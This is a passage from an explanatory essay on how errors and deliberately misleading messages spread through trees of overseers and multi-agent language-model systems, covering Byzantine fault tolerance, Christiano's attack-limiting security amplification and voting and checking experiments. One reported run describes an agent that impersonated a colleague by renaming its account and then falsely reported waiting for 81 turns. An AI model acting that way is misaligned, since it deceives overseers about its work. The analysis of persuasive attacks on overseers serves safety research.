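Each answer has only one reader, so R₀ equals m, which is never above 1. But an outbreak can start in many places in a large tree. The combined risk to the root follows the earlier sum for uncorrected errors, with m replacing s, the share of wrong subanswers that matter. It therefore stays bounded only if bm is below 1. If m is 50%, the average outbreak involves only two overseers, but in the six-level tree, with ε at one in a million, the root still fails about 2% of the time, some 20,000 times as often as an overseer working alone.

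### More copies, more readers

Redundancy can make this worse. If three copies of an overseer share one subanswer, a misleading subanswer has three readers instead of one, and R₀ rises from m to 3m, or from 0.4 to 1.2 when m is 40%. A vote among the three copies helps little. The subanswer misleads a majority 35% of the time if it misleads each copy independently, and 40% of the time if it misleads either all the copies or none.

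Storing answers for reuse raises R₀ much further. An obvious way to save work in HCH is to prove each lemma once and give the result to everyone who needs it. But if a thousand overseers read the stored proof, a misleading one has an R₀ of 1,000m, which is below 1 only if m is below 0.1%. The same applies to an overseer who sends messages to everyone. Xie and colleagues found that an error planted in a team's coordinator reached all the other agents, while one planted in a worker usually reached at most a few.

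Three separate subtrees give better protection against misleading answers as they pass up the tree. If answers have a fixed format and a computer counts them, the computer discards a lone misleading answer before any overseer reads it. But each subquestion now goes down to three overseers, so a bad overseer who asks ten subquestions has 30 readers, and the limit on m falls from 10% to 3.3%.

Discussion before a vote also exposes the voters to each other. Suppose one of three overseers is bad and persuades each of the others with probability m. The bad side needs only one convert for a majority, so it wins with probability

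g = 1 − (1 − m)².

As before, the vote reduces the error only if g is below one third, which requires m to be below 18%. When m is 5%, the error falls to 0.29ε. At 20% it rises to 1.08ε, so three overseers who talk do slightly worse than one.

### A model of contagion among agents

Removing links between agents to stop misleading messages also stops useful ones. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) works out when a network can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to be safe.

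They follow one false claim. An agent may not have met the claim, may have received it without using it, may be repeating it as true, or may have rejected it and kept the evidence against it. If each agent has k neighbours, the average number of new believers per believer is

R_err = kτa.

Here a is the chance that an agent who receives the claim adopts it, and τ is the average number of times a believer sends it along each link before being corrected. A newly introduced claim tends to spread if R_err is above 1.

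The paper's accuracy calculation assumes that each agent has an independent opinion that is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote of its own opinion and its neighbours'. An agent then needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. The table shows the paper's example of a network with 32 agents and τ = 0.12.

| Chance of adopting the claim | R_err with 16 neighbours | Most neighbours allowed for R_err below 1 |
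|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | all 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 |

In the last row, no network is both accurate and safe. The change at the threshold is gradual in a network this small. In simulations with a = 1/3, the claim spread to at least seven agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours and 19.6% of runs with 30.

The result depends on whether adding a link weakens the sender's other links. If a believer can send only a fixed total amount and must divide it among its neighbours, adding neighbours weakens every link and R_err stays the same. This might apply to an overseer who has to argue with each reader separately, but the tree can copy a written answer to any number of readers without weakening any link.

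Niu and colleagues then ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3 and 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Every copy had a private source supporting the right answer, labelled with a reliability of 74%, 78%, 80%, 82%, 86% or 90%. They made one copy start with the wrong answer, and its neighbours received that answer as a report with 80% reliability. They ran each question on three networks, where each copy had two, four or five neighbours.

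| Neighbours | Neighbours misled by the first copy, on average | Share of those exposed who adopted the error | Share of the other five copies misled in the end (12 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The second column is the number of neighbours times one third. The design fixed that fraction in advance, because two of the six private sources were less reliable than the false report. The model followed the labels in all 420 decisions, choosing the source with the higher number and answering "unsure" when the two were equal. The experiment therefore confirms that extra readers raise R₀ when m is constant, but it doesn't measure how easily a persuasive mistake misleads a model. Niu and colleagues describe it as a test of instruction-following.

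The last column shows how an outbreak with an R₀ above 1 can stop. With four or five neighbours, the error reached every copy whose source was weaker than the report, then stopped because there was nobody left to mislead. With two neighbours, better-informed copies often blocked it. A deliberation tree whose overseers are all copies of one person may lack such barriers, since an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade the next.

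### Components that lie

Computer scientists have studied components that send false information since around 1980. The standard account, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), describes a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants by messenger. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order. A component that can behave like a traitor has a Byzantine fault.

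If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones can't guarantee that they will both act alike and obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant reports being told to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must attack, so he has to obey the commander in both cases. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

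This case implies that coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. Suppose some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of f generals. A single traitor among the three would control only f parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which we have just seen is impossible.

Four generals are enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, and each then takes the majority of the three values they have. If a lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one, so the majority is correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three values and make the same choice. This takes nine messages. The version for two traitors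 among seven generals takes 156 messages, and the version for three among ten takes 3,609.

These numbers apply when a traitor can tell different people different things and lie about what others said. If nobody can forge or alter a signed order, two lieutenants who receive conflicting orders can compare them, see that the commander signed both, and fall back on a plan agreed in advance. Lamport and colleagues show that signatures make the problem solvable for any number of traitors. The software that runs a deliberation tree can provide much the same protection by delivering each text unchanged, with its author's name, to every reader.

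Fewer participants are needed when everyone has the same input. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), Schneider considers copies of a program that process the same requests in the same order, so all working copies give the same output. If at most f of 2f + 1 copies fail, at least f + 1 give the right output, and a reliable count finds this majority. If a failed copy always stops in a way that others can detect, f + 1 copies are enough, because any output that appears is correct.

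| What a failed participant can do | Participants needed for f failures | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell different participants different things | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Give a wrong output to a reliable counter | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Only stop, and visibly | f + 1 | 3 |

Readers given the same text may not all receive the same input. Lamport and colleagues warn that processors reading the same wire may disagree if its signal is halfway between 0 and 1. Similarly, one copy may read an ambiguous subanswer as support for the first transit design, while another reads it as support for the second.

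*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models. It justifies using 2f + 1 voters to tolerate f faulty ones by treating model errors as crash faults, "incorrect but not adversarial". But a crashed component stops, whereas a mistaken model gives a wrong answer. Schneider's majority argument would justify the same number without treating errors as crashes, if each question has one right output and the count is reliable. The assumption that f is small is harder to justify. If five voters are each independently wrong 5% of the time, a majority is wrong on about 0.1% of questions. But if one question in a hundred comes with a text that misleads each voter 80% of the time, the vote is wrong on about 1% of questions.

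All of the rules in the table take f as given, and their guarantees hold only if no more than f participants fail. Schneider notes that designers typically choose f from statistics on component reliability. For seven voters with an ε of 0.1%, an f of 3 looks more than enough, since four or more voters would err together only about 3.5 times in 100 billion if their errors were independent.

Failures that spread through messages undermine that choice, because f can grow while the overseers communicate. In the Byzantine theory, a traitor can lie to loyal generals but can't turn them into traitors, because loyal generals follow the procedure whatever they read. (The adversary in the quantum threshold theorem is similarly limited. It can coordinate faults but can't make them more likely than the theorem allows.) Worse, the Byzantine remedy for lying is to have everyone relay messages to everyone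 else, which gives a persuasive liar more readers.

### Questions too small to contain an attack

Christiano's reply was to limit what each overseer reads. In his terms, an attack is a sequence of messages, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group, that makes an overseer stop cooperating. He uses "security amplification" to mean combining overseers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

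The group handles a large question by breaking it into pieces, so that nobody reads the whole. An overseer can ask "when did [a] happen?" while [a] is only a pointer to a text that the overseer never opens. The pieces get simpler until they are too simple to split. Let k₀ be the complexity of these simplest questions and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack on one overseer. The plan requires

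k₀ < k_A.

The group can then break any question of complexity k_A or more into pieces below k_A, none of which contains an attack. Any attack on the group must be more complex than k_A. Christiano hoped to repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until no attack was simple enough for anyone to find.

To measure complexity, he imagined picking a query at random by some mixture of strategies, none of them actively malicious. One might type random characters, ask about an event in one's life, or choose a topic by repeated coin tosses. Half the time, one picks another random query Q and then a random subquery that comes up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces Q, its complexity is

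k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-10 logarithms, a query that turns up once in 100 million draws has a complexity of 8. Complexity depends less on a query's length than on how rarely it turns up, so a long but common question can be simpler than a short string of characters chosen for its effect.

Subqueries tend to be simpler under this measure because many questions lead to the same one. "When did [a] happen?" could come from asking whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has N subqueries, then

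µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′. The factor of 2 is there because the process picks a subquery only half the time. Suppose N is 16 and a hundred questions, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², lead to the same subquery. Its probability is at least 3.1 × 10⁻¹², so its complexity is about 0.5 lower than theirs. At that pace it takes eight levels to get from 12 down to 8.

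Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. He felt unsafe about 10³⁰ and didn't know where in between attacks would begin. He based the first figure on what people could test. One person writing a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce 2 million. He guessed that deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so a small team could do the equivalent of testing 100 million random queries.

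### Where the argument could fail

Subqueries are not necessarily simpler than their parent questions. With ten parents instead of a hundred, the formula above puts the subquery's probability at 3.1 × 10⁻¹³, which is lower than that of its parents, so the formula does not guarantee a simpler subquery. For N = 16, no single parent may account for more than 1/32 of the total, so a subquery must leave out enough detail to hide which question it came from. But a question about whether a particular contract is fair as a whole may keep nearly all of that detail. Christiano himself wrote that there was "no way that this is the right definition to use", and hoped for a better one.

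Testing can also miss attacks. A query with a probability of exactly 10⁻⁸ has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 million random draws, so finding no attacks doesn't show that every query that simple is safe. It does show, with 95% confidence, that a random draw has less than a 3 in 100 million chance of being an attack. But even at that rate, a tree with 1.1 million questions would have a 3% chance of including one, and an opponent who chooses the questions won't choose at random. A model trained to imitate the overseer may have weaknesses that the person lacks, so it needs a separate search for attacks.

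The budget is also smaller than it looks, because it has to cover everything an overseer reads. Otherwise, an attacker could spread an argument over several messages that are harmless on their own. If an overseer reads ten subanswers and only 10⁸ combinations are known to be safe, each subanswer can take about six values. Even 10³⁰ combinations would allow only a thousand values each.

An advantage of such tight limits is that people could in principle write down the overseer's response to each of the 10⁸ possible inputs, which would take about 500 person-years at the rate above. No argument can change an entry in a finished table, so a tree that looks up its answers has no message-borne failures, though every copy shares any wrong entries, which are its only mistakes.

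Questions that are each harmless might still combine to produce an unsafe plan. In Christiano's example, the group asks what the user wants and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks which action is best according to that description. The resulting plan pursues an imperfect description as far as possible, which no cooperative assistant would do. To avoid this, the overseer must understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and Christiano thought that would need further theoretical progress. He also worried that a large group might favour whatever patterns of thought spread best within it, whether or not they are helpful.

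The plan also gives up abilities that people can't divide into steps. Wei Dai, who often commented on Christiano's proposals, gave translation as an example. A fluent translator has learned from countless sentences and can't explain that knowledge in pieces. If no overseer may read a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. The plan may preserve image recognition better. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters describe an image to a judge who can't see it. Each claim rests on simpler ones, down to the colour of a single pixel, which the judge may check. He believed the honest debater could win quite easily.

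Christiano was willing to accept such losses if a large enough number of restricted overseers could still solve hard problems together. He thought the tree could then learn to use outside help, such as human translators. But a translator's report could also mislead its reader, so the tree would have to weigh each source's value against the risk of reading it.

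## What have experiments shown?

Giving each overseer very little to read guards against attacks and also reduces ordinary mistakes. The largest test of error correction with language models gave each call to the model the smallest possible task, a single move in a puzzle, and the calls voted on every move.

### A million moves without a mistake

The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, whose shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution in one reply fail on much smaller versions. *Lost in Context* (2026) lists the accuracy of five models from 2025. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved nearly every puzzle with five disks, 55% of those with eight and 2% of those with twelve. A constant error rate of about 0.2% per move would explain most of that decline, since eight disks take 255 moves and 0.998²⁵⁵ is about 60%. *A model of errors in transformers*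 (2026) also attributes the collapse in accuracy to an accumulation of small random errors. It used a version of the puzzle with shuffled disk labels, so the models could not recite a memorised solution.

Meyerson and colleagues therefore used a separate call for each move. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that did not reason at length before answering. Every prompt included a rule for choosing the move: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move of another disk. The model replied with its move and the resulting positions. About one reply in a thousand was wrong, and this rate hardly changed as the puzzle grew.

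An answer won as soon as it led every other by k votes. If the error rate ε is the same at every step and all the wrong votes agree, the chance that all s moves are right is

(1 + (ε/(1 − ε))^k)^(−s).

When the error rate per move, ε, is 0.1%, accepting the first reply almost never completes a million moves without error. Requiring a lead of two votes succeeds 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three succeeds 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues aimed for a 95% chance of success and chose a lead of k = 3, which is the smallest sufficient lead for any ε between about 0.02% and 0.36%.

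If a task has s steps, each step is decided when one answer leads by k votes, and each vote is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of votes is roughly sk/(1 − 2ε), or 3.15 million in this case. At this error rate, increasing the required lead by one vote allows a task about a thousand times as long, so the number of votes grows only as s ln s.

Under this formula, a run costs least when each call asks for one move. A vote on m moves helps only if all of them are right, so asking for m moves per call multiplies the cost by about 1/(1 − ε)^(m−1). If ε is 1%, asking for a thousand moves per call would make the run about 23,000 times as expensive.

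The run finished without a wrong move, and nearly all of its votes came in the first three rounds. A weaker rule, in which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have produced a perfect solution.

### Errors that fell on the same steps

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested this by collecting two sets of replies to the same 10,000 steps, and no step had two wrong replies. This was weak evidence for the assumption. Independent errors at a rate of 0.1% would coincide on an average of only 0.01 steps in a sample that size, and a joint error rate 300 times higher could still have produced none.

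The full run covered a hundred times as many steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps. The actual number was much higher when the analysis accepted long replies and repaired faulty formatting. The excess arises because θ, the error rate on a given question, varies between questions.

To reduce the overlap, the researchers discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (words or pieces of words). Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of these long replies, the model mistook a covered disk for a free one and found three legal moves, although the rule guarantees exactly one. It wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think" and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit. Such replies were too rare to change the average error rate much,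 but discarding them removed some of the double errors.

Step 10,241 took 18 rounds, far more than any other. The correct move put disk 2 on top of disk 13. In the published examples of wrong replies, the model read one peg's list from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 at the bottom for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. One reply wrote disk 13 at the start of the list and another wrote it at the end. The software required exact matches, so it counted these as different answers and split the votes for the same mistake. That probably helped the right answer, which won and then increased its lead when the researchers drew more samples.

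### A shorter puzzle that defeated the vote

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same kind of voting to Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, two blocks of n coloured pieces face each other in a row and have to change places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As before, each call made one move, the prompt contained the winning strategy, and an answer needed a lead of three votes. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method broke down beyond n = 11, where the puzzle takes at least 168 moves.

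The number of steps matters much less here than how the errors are distributed across them. On the Towers of Hanoi, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step, for puzzles of up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it was close to zero on most steps but above 50% on a few. If the error rate on a step is 60% and the wrong votes all agree, voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer only 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten reduces this to 1.7%.

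These results also bear on Patel and colleagues' *The Six Sigma Agent*, which treats errors as independent because each call gets a different random seed and sampling temperature. Different seeds make the votes on a step independent of each other, but they don't change the step's θ. The paper's model also assumes that each call is right more than half the time, which is false on the hard steps.

The hard steps mostly differed between models, which suggests that a mixed group could outvote some of these mistakes. But mixing models of different ability can also cause failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) analyses a vote of three agents and attributes most failures on its harder cases to the two weaker agents, which fail on the same case and outvote the strongest.

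Pushkin and Abbé's remedy was to give the model a little more context. Several copies first propose the next move, and the software accepts it if they all agree. Otherwise, copies plan eight moves ahead, some from the current position and some from the position before it. The software rejects plans that contradict moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. Planning ahead lets a copy notice that a move leads to trouble. The method slightly lowered o4-mini's accuracy on the easy steps but raised it on the hardest ones, and the model could then solve puzzles up to n = 13. More votes could not have achieved this, because the improvement came from lowering θ. But since only disagreement triggers the extra planning, the software still accepts a mistake that every copy makes.

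### When a model has to keep its own place

In both puzzles, software carried the positions from one call to the next. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave this job to a model. The task was to compute an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a text, in 196 dependent steps, where an error at any step spoils the result. One copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b, called the driver, chose each operation and copied four large numbers from step to step. In the hardest version, other copies did the arithmetic, with three votes on every result.

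Voting worked well for the arithmetic. A typical mistake was subtracting 2³² once instead of twice, and such mistakes seldom got two of the three votes. When a run failed, the cause was nearly always the driver, whose output was not put to a vote. If the driver had copied a number wrongly, correcting every arithmetic result did not rescue the run. The driver therefore limited the reliability of the whole system, as von Neumann's last gate did. On the better of two hosting services, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash got it right, which is equivalent to an error rate of about 0.25% per step. That rate excludes another 71 runs that produced no hash, some of which were aborted during development.

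Voting on the driver's decisions would have been harder. The driver needed to see its own earlier reasoning, and its success rate collapsed when the researchers removed that reasoning, so a fresh copy could not take over as it could in the Towers of Hanoi. Seven long runs that failed also skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the algorithm's 64, which no successful run did, so copies of the driver would be likely to make such a mistake together.

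### Checking instead of voting

Zhao and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and had it check its answers. They built chains of 16 mathematics problems in which each answer supplied a number for a later problem. The table gives results for 70 chains that they had set aside during development.

| Method | Final answer right | Every link right | Input tokens per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
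| Whole chain in one call | 65 of 70 | 64 of 70 | 1,311 |
| One problem per call, with the full history | 67 of 70 | 65 of 70 | 35,124 |
| One problem per call, with only the answers it needs, then a check | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 | 3,217 |

The checked method's advantage over the single call comes from five chains. If the two methods were equally good, all five would favour the same one in about one experiment in 16. For the six chains with a wrong link, the figure would be one in 32. The comparison also varies how much each call reads, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking. The checked method made no errors in 1,120 links, but its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% per link, and six levels of a deliberation tree contain a thousand times as many questions as the number of links tested.

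Another test used chains of 16 calculations with 16-digit numbers. The model was wrong on 4.9% of steps, which implies that 45% of chains should succeed without correction, and 51 out of 100 did. The average error rate was enough to predict how uncorrected chains would do, but not how well voting would work, because repeated sampling showed that the error rate varied sharply between states of the calculation. In a small trial, voting among 15 samples still made no mistakes in 96 steps.

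The checker also treated the model's own errors differently from errors the researchers had planted, so a designer who tests a checker on planted errors may misjudge how many real ones it will catch.

The reliable method that used the least computation checked the calculation after every four steps and repeated all four if the check failed. It solved 99 of 100 chains using the equivalent of about 25 calls per chain, whereas 15 votes on each of 16 steps would take 240. However, the check was an ordinary program that computed the correct result itself from the known constants of the four steps.

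### Why a perfect check removes the logarithm

Zhao and colleagues also proved that voting needs more computation per step as a task gets longer, while perfect checking doesn't. Their proof uses the hidden path described earlier, where an agent that takes a wrong turn sees nothing unusual afterwards.

At each fork, the agent has to work out which branch the samples favour, by a margin of γ. Let D be the amount of information in one sample, which is at most 3γ² when γ is no more than one half. An agent that takes a samples on average chooses the wrong branch with probability at least

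¼ · e^(−Da).

For the whole path to fail with probability of at most δ, the error probabilities at the n forks can add up to no more than about 2δ. The cheapest way to meet this limit is to spread the risk evenly, which leaves each fork an error of 2δ/n. Solving for a gives

a ≥ (1/D) · ln(n/8δ).

The logarithm appears because a longer path has to divide the same total risk among more forks, and the agent can't repair a mistake at any of them.

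If the check is perfect, a wrong answer never passes, so there is no risk of error to divide among the steps. When each attempt has a 5% chance of being wrong (ε = 5%), the agent needs about 1.05 attempts per step on average, regardless of the path's length.

An imperfect check brings the dependence on length back. Longer tasks need more checks per answer to keep out the wrong ones, and every added check also rejects some right ones. Let p_r be the chance that a check rejects a right answer and p_a the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If each answer must pass enough checks to keep the total failure rate below δ, the number of calls to the model grows in proportion to

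n · (n/δ)^α, where α = ln(1/(1 − p_r)) / ln((1 − p_r)/p_a).

A checker that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones has an α of only 0.017, so it requires few extra attempts. A checker that accepts half the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones has an α of 0.30. If overseers are wrong 1% of the time, seven checks of this second kind on every answer would keep a six-level tree's failure rate to about 0.1%. But only one right answer in 128 would pass all seven, so each question would need about 130 attempts.

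### What reaches the root of an agent tree

Most agents in use today write summaries and reports for one another, which software can't count as votes. Because the agents below a node do different work, a finding left out of one summary won't appear in another. A study by He of public agent logs estimates how much is lost this way.

The estimate comes from research agents that search the web and then write their next message. A search result counts as kept if the message mentions its address or distinctive words from its title. In the 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, the agents kept it 57.1% of the time. The model assumes the same loss at every level of a tree, and it also accounts for lost instructions. Using logs of 1,012 runs by teams of agents, He estimates that an agent understands 93.9% of the briefs it receives from another. Under these assumptions, each added level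 retains 0.571 × 0.939, or 53.6%, of the findings.

With losses this large, a tree needs some other advantage over a single agent that reads everything. In He's model, the advantage is that the root reads less, and so takes in fewer mistakes that would stay with it until the end. If there are N findings and k levels, the root reads N^(1/k) items. When each item is wrong with probability ε, the chance that all of them are right is

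(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k)).

The best depth maximises the product of this chance and the share of findings kept. The table shows the calculation for 100 findings with ε at 2%.

| Levels | Findings kept, relative to one level | Chance that the root reads nothing wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 13% | 13% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 91% | 26% |

Two levels are best here and for the median session in a large set of coding-agent logs. The largest 1% of sessions would justify three, and even a million findings would need only four at this error rate. In practice, only 7.8% of the sessions used any subagents, and none of those subagents had subagents of their own.

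The 57.1% figure measures what gets passed on, whether or not it is true. An agent that sensibly ignores an irrelevant search result also counts as having lost it. In the solubility example, the root overseer needs only two figures from everything the other overseers read. The loss therefore can't be used to estimate ε for a deliberation tree.

The 6.1% rate of misunderstood briefs is closer to an error rate, because an overseer who answers a different question has failed. It is about seven times the 0.83% limit for three-way votes with ten subquestions, although a vote among nine separate copies could tolerate it. He regards the figure as an upper bound, and the data behind it come mainly from a single agent framework.

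A more basic problem is that the model makes a summary as likely to be wrong as a single finding, however many findings it combines. This assumes that mistakes made lower in the tree disappear along with the temporary agents that made them, which is close to assuming that the tree corrects its errors.

Logs of failed runs suggest that agents' mistakes often go uncorrected. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failures of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate the logs. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the failures, the log contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the wrong information.

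In one published run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 56 of the 95 failed runs, the fault was in a plan or policy, so an agent that went back to an earlier state and tried again would have repeated it. Zhao and colleagues' chains, by contrast, recovered because a fresh attempt at the arithmetic usually gave a different result. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often agents catch their mistakes.

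### People who see only one step

Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied how to divide thinking among many people, tested part of the idea with human participants. The researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps.

When people judged the main claim with no argument beneath it, they did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones. With one or two levels of argument, their combined judgments did better than chance across a range of settings. People could recognise some false claims by spotting an implausible step in the supporting argument, even though nobody saw the whole argument. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and noted limitations in its method.

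If one rejected step is enough to reject a claim, longer sound arguments are more likely to be wrongly rejected in this kind of evaluation. If participants wrongly reject 10% of good steps, a sound argument with seven steps is accepted only 48% of the time. For 90% of such arguments to be accepted, participants could wrongly reject no more than 1.5% of good steps, or several people would have to vote on each step.

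Informal relay games tested whether people can continue someone else's work. Each player spent ten minutes on a hard mathematics or programming problem, then passed written notes to a player who had never seen it. One problem was to find the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to form exactly five cubes. The teams struggled, and the organiser could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

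One player's account suggests that the notes were the problem. They sometimes ran to ten pages with no clear next step, and reading them took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The complete state of the work in the Towers of Hanoi fits in three short lists, but the relay players first had to work out what the state of their work was, and an error-correcting vote would not have helped them do that.

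### What each study tested and what it supplied

The table separates the assumptions that each study put to the test from those that its design took care of.

| Study | Tested | Supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Meyerson and colleagues, Towers of Hanoi | Whether votes among copies of one model can correct errors over a million steps | The strategy, the division into steps, one right answer per step and an exact count |
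| Pushkin and Abbé | Whether error rates stay below one half on every step | The strategy, the division into steps and an exact count |
| Pai and Xian | Whether a model can keep track of a long calculation without a vote on its own decisions | The algorithm and its division into steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | Whether checks prevent errors from accumulating, and whether error rates are equal | The order of the problems and, for the arithmetic, a perfect check |
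| He | How many findings and instructions get passed on | The assumption that mistakes at lower levels disappear |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether agents in failed runs used the evidence against a mistake | A sample that contained only failures |
| Ought | Whether people can judge one step without seeing the rest | The arguments, already divided into steps |

Meyerson and colleagues' multiplication experiment came closer to a deliberation tree, because the model also had to split the problems. But they kept the depth at five, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors would have grown in a deeper tree. All the copies that combined a pair of results also received the same pair, and the tree model has no fixed threshold for that arrangement. A test for a threshold would send each question to separate copies, let each copy choose its own subquestions, and measure the error at the root as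 the tree gets deeper.

None of the studies in the table planted a message designed to mislead its reader. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik exclude debate between language models from their reliability theorem because the messages in a debate can be both persuasive and wrong.
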